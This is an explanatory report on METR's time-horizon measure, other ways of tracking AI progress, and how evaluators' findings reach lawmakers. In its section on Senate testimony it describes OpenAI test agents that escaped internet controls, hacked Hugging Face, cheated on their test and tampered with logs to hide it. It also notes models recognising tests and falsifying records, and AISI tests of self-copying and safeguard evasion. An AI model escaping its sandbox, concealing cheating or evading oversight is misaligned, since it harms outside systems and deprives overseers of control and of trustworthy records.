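Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of models released between 2019 and early 2025 doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. To calculate the interval, they randomly resampled their data 10,000 times, varying the groups of related tasks, the tasks within each group and the runs on each task, and refitted the trend line each time. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks and runs were included, but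 not for the possibility that software tasks are a poor guide to other work.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any individual model's time horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, all the models' horizons rise together. Even if every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the line would be higher but no steeper, so the doubling time would be the same.

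Kwa and colleagues also checked the trend in three other ways. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizons. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources, but improved on them at a similar rate. The third check used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and gave a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the benchmark's time labels. Its annotators estimated how long each repair would take someone who knew the code, which may understate how long the easier repairs would take a contractor. If the labels on easy tasks are too short, the time horizon appears to grow faster than it really does as models move from easy tasks to hard ones.

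The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, so most of that rise fell in the range where difficulty hardly changes.

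METR fits an exponential trend, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates towards infinity. METR decided against a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of slowing, and without data from a slowdown, tiny changes in the early points would move the predicted ceiling enormously. These are good reasons for describing past growth as exponential, but they don't show that it will continue.

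### Longer tasks and a faster trend

The first paper already showed signs that progress was speeding up. The result for o3 was well above the long-run trend, and Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might be faster from 2024 onwards. METR has since revised the measurement twice.

| Version | Tasks | Tasks of eight hours or more | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0, March 2025 | 170 | 14 | About 7 months since 2019; 165 days since 2023 |
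| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 31 | 131 days since 2023 |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | More than before | About 3.6 months |

*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on LessWrong, gives a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days on the first suite and 131 days on the second. Both figures cover the same period, so the drop comes largely from changes to the test, including new software for running it. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023, so it can't directly compare the two suites over the whole period since 2019.

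The longer tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest.

The new suite soon became too easy as well. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours. That range was too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

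METR told donors in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the expanded suite was already close to saturation. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The chart could still show that a model was very capable, but it could no longer reliably distinguish a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one.

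In its update of 20 November, METR tried to get past this limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly half the original seven months, but not far below the 131 days (4.3 months) of Time Horizon 1.1.

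The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and cost is one obvious reason. Timing one person on a 160-hour task takes a month of full-time work. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere, a single attempt costs $24,000. If about half the attempts fail, as they did on the harder tasks in the first suite, METR would pay nearly $50,000 for each usable completion time. As tasks get longer, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long they would take people.

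Some of the new tasks call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

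Two kinds of task are too few to establish a trend, and there is no answer key for evaluation design, so judgments of its quality depend partly on what METR's researchers value. But designing tests and weighing arguments are a large part of an AI researcher's job, and a model could keep doubling its time horizon on checkable tasks every few months while still judging poorly which experiment to run next.

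### What the doubling time does to a forecast

A horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every D months will reach h₀ × 2^(m/D) after m months. Starting from 16 hours, the highest level that METR considered reliable in May, the two doubling times give very different forecasts:

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| After one year | About 52 hours | About 160 hours |
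| After two years | About 170 hours | About 1,600 hours |

Kwa and colleagues count 167 hours as a month of full-time work. The model would reach month-long tasks after about two years at the slower rate, or about one year at the faster rate. At the faster rate, it would reach tasks that take close to ten months by the end of the second year.

An error in the starting level affects a forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon is 8 hours instead of 16, every later milestone arrives one doubling time late, which is seven months on the slow trend and 3.6 months on the fast one. An error in the doubling time grows with every year of the forecast. Even within the original confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, a 16-hour horizon could grow to anywhere from 46 to 73 hours after a year.

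But the level also matters when it is very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6, from five to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the fast rate and more than two years at the slow one. A forecaster who starts from the top of the interval will expect month-long tasks much sooner than one who starts from the bottom, even if they agree on the pace.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026. METR then measured Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, as in the old trend, it would reach 24 hours by September. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra says it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. She also cited Opus 4.6's results on 19 software tasks that METR thought would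 take people more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

Extrapolating the fast trend could overestimate future progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on Time Horizon 1.1, points out that a seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year, while the recent rate is closer to tenfold. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, arguing that developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for successful attempts, and can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. The November update, which puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, shows no such slowdown yet, but the prediction still has a year to run.

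### A scale without human times

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale and avoids the cost of timing people. It works even when no two models have taken all the same tests. The approach comes from item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score is

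1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with capability in place of the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. METR fixes the difficulty of a task in advance by timing people doing it. Epoch estimates difficulties and capabilities together by finding the values that best fit all the known scores.

An invented example shows how this links models that have no test in common. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A middle model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a new model scores 70% on the hard one. If both slopes are set to 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0, the old model's capability is 0 and the middle model's is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The middle model's 20% on the hard benchmark then puts that benchmark's difficulty at about 3.6, and the new model's 70% puts the new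 model's capability at about 4.4. The new model is therefore about as far above the middle model as the middle model is above the old one.

The real index uses far more scores, so Epoch can also estimate the slopes. When a benchmark becomes too easy, Epoch can add harder ones, provided some models have scores on both the old and new benchmarks. This makes the index better suited than any single benchmark to measuring progress over long periods.

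The units of Epoch's index are much harder to interpret than hours. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so Epoch fixed the scale at launch by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nobody can say what kind of job a ten-point gain lets a model do. Because capability takes the place of a logarithm in the formula, a steady yearly rise in points corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The same progress may therefore appear as a straight line on Epoch's chart and a steep curve on a plot of METR's hours with a linear scale.

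In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI with roughly equal scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a much larger gap between them when Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Astra averaged 65% against the standard Epoch expects of employees, 17 points below Fable, and no model fully met the standard on any task. An index built from benchmarks reflects only what the benchmarks test, and two models with the same average may be good at different things.

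The ECI and similar indices can also show whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Another benchmark, WeirdML V2, didn't show the same acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before models learned to reason at length, too little to reveal a change reliably. Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

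### Votes and real work

LMArena and other preference rankings compare models with each other instead of with a task, and use a statistical model to turn users' votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%. The ratings measure how fast newer models are overtaking older ones in users' preferences. They show little about how long or difficult a job a model can do, because users may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, and two models of very different ability may do equally well on an easy question.

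Trials of real work test AI on tasks from people's jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These four numbers allow a rough estimate of the pace. In October the agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the two sets of tasks were otherwise similar, the agents' time horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than METR's original trend. But researchers probably give harder work to better agents, in which case the true improvement was larger.

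The time horizon is far shorter on OpenAI's internal tasks than on METR's. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours puts the 50% horizon at a few hours, whereas METR's suite had given readings above 16 hours since May. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. Success also varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that serve its models to users.

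Most researchers don't leave AI to work alone, so METR has also tried measuring people and AI together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

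This design avoids asking people how much time AI saves them, which METR's 2025 trial had shown they can badly misjudge. It also measures pace directly, since it compares one generation of models with the next on identical work. But the study was a pilot on a single task, and a program's running time is very easy to check. The speed-up might be quite different for someone choosing what to research.

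METR has also tried measuring progress in dollars. In July 2026 it introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

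Six AI models each got up to $10,000 per run to improve on the volunteers' work. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster. Unlike a time horizon, an expenditure horizon accounts for the cost of running the AI, including the computing for its experiments. A model that can do a 16-hour job may still be a poor choice if a person could do it for less.

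## How do outside findings reach lawmakers, and do they change decisions?

Few legislators will read a paper on time horizons. They are more likely to see its result mentioned briefly in a written submission, a witness's testimony at a hearing, or an official review of the science. In each case, someone chooses which number to pass on and which caveats to leave out. Showing that lawmakers cited a finding is also much easier than showing that it changed their decisions.

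### METR's letter to the White House

In January 2025 President Trump told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to draw up a national plan for AI. OSTP asked the public for ideas, and METR replied on 15 March, days before it published its first paper on time horizons.

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) gave officials a preview of its finding that AI's time horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from tasks of a few seconds to over 30 minutes. It projected that if the trend continued, AI would handle month-long tasks at or above the level of human experts within another five years.

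Those two statements don't quite agree. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, or one every nine months over five years. At that pace, a 30-minute horizon would take more than six years to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The five-year forecast requires the paper's seven-month doubling time, which METR didn't give. "More than 100-fold" was a safe minimum, but an official who extrapolated from it would have predicted a later date than METR did.

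METR also referred to "a given level of reliability" without saying that the level was 50%, and it didn't mention that most of the tasks were software work. An official could easily have concluded that AI would soon do a month's work reliably. METR's own professionals had failed about half their attempts on the harder tasks, which makes the comparison with human experts more defensible than it looks, but officials had no way of knowing that either.

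The forecast METR gave the White House now looks cautious. If METR's latest doubling time holds, models will be able to do tasks that take a person a month around the middle of 2027, almost three years earlier than forecast.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July. It opens with a quotation from Trump about the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is some distance from METR's opening concerns about autonomy, self-accelerating research and models that hide their goals. Even so, some of the headings in *America's AI Action Plan* are close to what METR had asked for:

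| METR's recommendation | Nearest item in the plan | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Work with AI companies on information security and internal controls | "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" | Similar aim |
| Have NIST lead on how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities | "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" | Similar aim |
| Prepare to require reports on large training runs, outside oversight and stronger security | No matching heading; the first in the list is "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" | Opposed in spirit |
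| Measure how far AI companies and other critical industries are automating research | A research hub on AI's effects on the labour market | Loosely related |

The last item comes from a summary by Hujber, who counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan. The hub would assess AI's effect on jobs in general. METR had wanted something narrower and more urgent, an early warning that AI companies were handing their own research over to AI. For instance, it suggested that developers report how much they spend on computing compared with staff.

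America's AI Action Plan overlaps with METR's advice that the government do research or help companies, but differs from its advice that the government be ready to impose duties on them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, says the plan applies mainly to government and not to the private sector. The law firm McDermott's *White House releases “America's AI Action Plan”* calls the plan's goals nonbinding.

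The overlap between METR's letter and the plan doesn't show that METR persuaded anyone, because it could have occurred even if nobody at OSTP had read the letter. OSTP received 10,068 submissions, by the count of the think tank IFP, and IAPP's *AI in every home* puts the number from organisations and academics at about 755. Many of these presumably asked for better testing. A House task force co-led by the Democrat Ted Lieu had already done so in December 2024, before OSTP asked for comments. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) lists "advancing AI evaluations" among the task force's recommendations that later matched the plan.

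It is hard to trace the influence of comments submitted in response to a request like this one. METR's letter ends with a notice that the government may reuse its contents without attribution, so an official could have copied whole sentences without readers knowing. A recommendation that only METR had made would be better evidence of influence if it appeared in the plan. The best candidate is the one about computing and staff costs, but none of the plan's headings covers it.

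### Testimony about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test had got past the controls keeping them off the internet. The agents had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code and AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and reported in August. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists METR's president, Chris Painter, first among the witnesses.

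Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, gives the main figures from Painter's testimony, which concentrated on what the agents had done. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to conceal this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter told senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal.

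In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) opens his written statement by arguing that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". His main request was therefore that the government and AI companies tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. In Krishnan's account, Painter came closest to discussing the time horizon when he said that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. He did not tell senators how often agents succeed at such tasks or how quickly the length of tasks they can complete is growing.

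Daniel Kokotajlo talked mostly about the future. He worked on forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gives a personal guess of about 50% that companies will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Companies would then run agent swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would depend on the agents' own explanations to understand what was happening.

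Kokotajlo also expects misbehaviour to become harder to notice because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to falsify the records.

Kokotajlo recommended far more transparency, which would include incident logs and the share of computing that companies devote to alignment and control, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also recommended moving computing away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing for it, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower figure.

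Painter and Kokotajlo gave senators very different kinds of evidence. Someone with OpenAI's logs could check Painter's count of agents today, but nobody can check Kokotajlo's forecast, which he labeled a guess, before the end of 2028. Figures also became less precise as they passed between witnesses, even though both experts were on the same panel. Painter put the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face at about 700, while Kokotajlo described the swarm as "about a thousand strong". The difference doesn't affect Kokotajlo's argument.

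Most senators at the hearing used the evidence to support positions they already held. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he had announced a bill to require this the day before the hearing, so the testimony can't have prompted it. His Republican colleagues Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. Richard Blumenthal urged support for an earlier bill he had written with Hawley, which would set up a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy.

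Some of the exchanges did follow the evidence. Ashley Moody, a Republican, questioned witnesses about incident reporting, and Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. Several members supported Painter's call for more disclosure. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked, then asked Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI communicated in ways that people couldn't interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers had seen partly unreadable reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

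Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. This is normal, and a subcommittee on disaster management was unlikely to settle national AI policy in one hearing. Painter's request for disclosure did gain some supporters in public.

Evaluators also speak to lawmakers in private. Two weeks earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders was due to host an hour-long closed briefing for senators from both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the three speakers as METR's Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark. A private briefing may well persuade more people than a televised one, because senators can admit confusion, but it leaves outsiders almost no record to follow.

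### The International AI Safety Report

Evaluators choose what goes into their own letters and testimony, but they have less control over the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and it makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition came out in January 2025, two months before METR published its time horizon measure.

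METR soon quoted the first edition in a letter to the White House. The quoted passage describes how AI already helps to build software, chips and AI itself, and ends with the admission that the effect on the pace of progress "has received little study". METR placed the quotation just before its own test results on AI research tasks, then recommended that the government measure how far companies have automated research. Official reviews can help evaluators as well as pass on their findings, because the argument for new measurements is stronger when an international panel has acknowledged the gap than when only METR has pointed it out.

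The time horizon was available for the second edition, in February 2026. In the summary, Bengio's team told governments that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure appears to be the time horizon at an 80% success rate, since METR had estimated 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at that rate. At a 50% success rate, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. The team chose "reliably" to convey the success rate, "some tasks" to convey uncertainty about which jobs the result covers, and "coding" to convey the limits of the test suite. They also gave two figures a year apart and left readers to work out the pace.

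For a minister with no training in statistics, the summary's wording is probably better than METR's own in its letter to the White House. The 80% level is closer to what most people mean by being able to do a job, and the sentence makes clear that the finding is about programming. But a minister who read the summary and an adviser who had seen METR's chart would have come to the same meeting with correct figures that differed by a factor of about ten.

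A yearly report also goes out of date quickly when its subject moves this fast. At METR's latest doubling time, a figure that is correct on publication is about ten times too low a year later. The report's editors have tried to deal with this by issuing shorter updates between editions. Printing a doubling time beside each figure would also help, because readers could roughly update it themselves.

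### Who cites research, and what regulators do with it

METR's experience is only one case, so it may not be typical. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the evidence that people submit when American agencies ask for comments on AI. They searched the government's official register for AI terms and, from 208 results, kept 40 "dockets" (proposed rules or requests for information) that were mainly about AI and had led to some government response.

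The 40 dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text. They used a language model to extract every citation from the remaining 2,664 and tested its work against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of each comment and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

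Companies cited surprisingly few sources in their comments, and most of those were websites. Comments of the same length from universities, governments, trade associations, and campaign groups and other civil society organisations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. The gap was much wider for research articles. Universities cited them at about eight times the rate that companies did, and civil society organisations at more than three times.

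This is some evidence against the common fear that AI companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies can produce. It doesn't show that companies lack influence. Tran and colleagues point out that companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, and may put less effort into footnotes because they don't need them.

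Self-citation was common across sectors. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 commenters made 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so frequent self-citation was a habit of particular organisations more than of any one sector. Companies stood out for how often they cited their own preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64% of companies' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities.

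METR's letter to the White House fits the pattern. Five of its 25 footnotes lead to METR's own website, and its most striking number, the 100-fold growth, came from a METR paper that nobody outside METR could read yet. Tran and colleagues suggest that a comment resting mainly on its author's own work gives regulators a narrower range of evidence, whoever the author is. That concern is fair, but nobody else had measured the time horizon on that scale, so METR could hardly have cited anyone else for it. The remedy is for other groups to repeat the measurement, since a ban on self-citation would only have kept the number from officials.

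Tran and colleagues counted what commenters supplied but did not measure its effect on regulators. Many of the 40 dockets never led to a regulation, so there was often no outcome to compare. For evidence of effect, they cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited public comments, about two thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text of the rule. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies are legally required to consider comments on a proposed rule, and a record of answering the serious ones helps them defend the rule in court.

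This suggests that citations in government documents are a weak measure of an evaluator's success. But the two-thirds figure isn't a failure rate, because people who support a proposed rule want its text to stay as it is, and a good comment may stop an agency from weakening it. The remaining third isn't a success rate either, since the agency may have already planned the change or made it for somebody else. METR's letter has no citation to count. OSTP was collecting ideas for a plan, so the legal duty to consider comments on proposed rules didn't apply.

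Tran and colleagues also describe a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials that is more encouraging for evaluators. The officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, which evaluators can supply more easily than most commenters can. However, what regulators say they value may differ from what influences their decisions.

Legislators choose their evidence more freely than agencies do, and they tend to choose differently by party. Tran and colleagues cite work by Alexander Furnas and others on the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks use. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both the Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned sides. The figure is low partly because a paper with a single citation can't have users on both sides. It also covers science in general, and AI may be less divided for now. For example,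 Hawley and Blumenthal, from opposite parties, both wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face in the same week. Still, the figure suggests that an evaluator can become one party's source without changing its research.

### Incidents and trend lines

METR's trend line had been public for 16 months when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on Tuesday 21 July 2026. By Thursday, members of the House had proposed two bills, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let federal authorities halt a dangerous model. The other bill, from six members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security auditors.

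Attention to AI's progress had been growing before the attack, though slowly and in general terms. In mid-2025 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* described a House hearing that was mostly rhetoric about democracy and authoritarianism but included some excellent questions. On 4 June 2026 Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that frontier capabilities were "advancing rapidly" (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Eight weeks later senators could cite the attack itself, and the Senate Commerce Committee quotes Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, using it to argue for strong federal testing. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a set of letters to the companies that similarly gave the campaign for federal standards a "vivid, concrete example".

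So incidents seem to have moved lawmakers faster than trend lines did. But the sponsors probably had the idea for a system of accredited auditors, and perhaps the text, beforehand, since it is unlikely that anyone designed one in two days. According to Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, Senator Mark Warner had proposed before OpenAI's disclosure that companies send their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that policy proposals often sit around for years until some event opens a "window" for them. If that happened here, years of work on capabilities may have contributed to the proposals, and the attack opened the window.

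The best evidence that an outside finding changed what an official did also comes from Hugging Face. On 9 September, Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open an investigation. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the letter cited METR and Redwood's August findings to support its central charge, that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and carried on testing. Hawley asked 16 questions, including why the company had continued, and three weeks later he chaired the hearing at which Painter spoke.

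METR and Redwood were one influence among several. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* quotes Hawley as saying that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted him to act. Journalists were also finding at the time that OpenAI's agents had used a string of outside websites to communicate, and Anthropic and Meta had reported breaches of their own. The day before Hawley's letter, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, accusing the company and its rivals of putting competition ahead of safety. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* attributes lawmakers' response partly to that resignation. Hawley might have investigated without METR, but his charge would have been vaguer.

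METR's time horizon took years of work and, as far as press accounts show, reached the September hearing as one remark about tasks that take days. Its report on a single incident took weeks and helped to start a Senate investigation. Unlike a doubling time, for which nobody in particular is to blame, an incident has a victim, a responsible company and a date, and a senator can ask a chief executive about it.

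Incidents are a poor guide to the pace of progress. Lawmakers hear only about those that companies disclose or journalists uncover, whereas METR chooses its tasks in advance and gives them to one model after another. A rise in reported incidents could mean more capable agents, more agents, weaker controls or more honest companies. Accounts of incidents can also change. The Next Web reports that independent testers traced three of the breaches to one testing vendor, which makes them look less like three separate warnings. Laws that respond to an incident also tend to be tailored to it. The bill that Hawley announced before the hearing deals with hacking and reckless design. It might deter another incident like the Hugging Face one, but it would do little to help the government learn how capable next year's models will be.

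Lawmakers are paying attention faster, but this hasn't yet led to firmer decisions. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal responded that companies could simply stop being morally bound. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* described Congress's chance of passing an AI safety law before the November election as remote, and Mother Jones noted that most AI bills had never reached a vote in committee. Expert advice given without an incident had been no more effective. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, partly on safeguards, but Congress did little about it.

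The evidence behind Hawley's letter existed only because OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days of supervised access. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, complained to Altman that this was no substitute for releasing the records. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes a proposal from Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI for a federal body modelled on the one that investigates plane crashes. The body could demand documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR to help. A company could then no longer keep an incident from lawmakers by refusing to let investigators in.

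## What do governments test, commission and require themselves?

UK AISI and CAISI have no legal right to see an unreleased model. Like METR, they test released models and the unreleased ones that developers agree to share. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give CAISI models with few or no safeguards, on terms similar to those that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2024.

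A government laboratory still has advantages that a nonprofit can't buy. It has access to secret intelligence and doesn't depend on sales or donations. It also works for the people who will act on its results, and can brief a minister before a model comes out. AISI wrote in December 2025, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Most of its early findings were therefore closer to private advice than to a public good.

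In return, the laboratory depends on politicians, who choose its director, set its budget and decide whether it may publish. In the autumn of 2026 the American centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It published its evaluations of Chinese models under its old name, CAISI.

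### Two years of British tests

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on its tests of more than 30 models. For its headline trend, AISI applied METR's time-horizon method to its own hacking tasks. The 50% time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. Other measures also rose steeply:

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
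|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Success on software tasks of at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Success on simplified steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Expert time needed to get past a leading model's biology safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

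The last row is good news, though AISI eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

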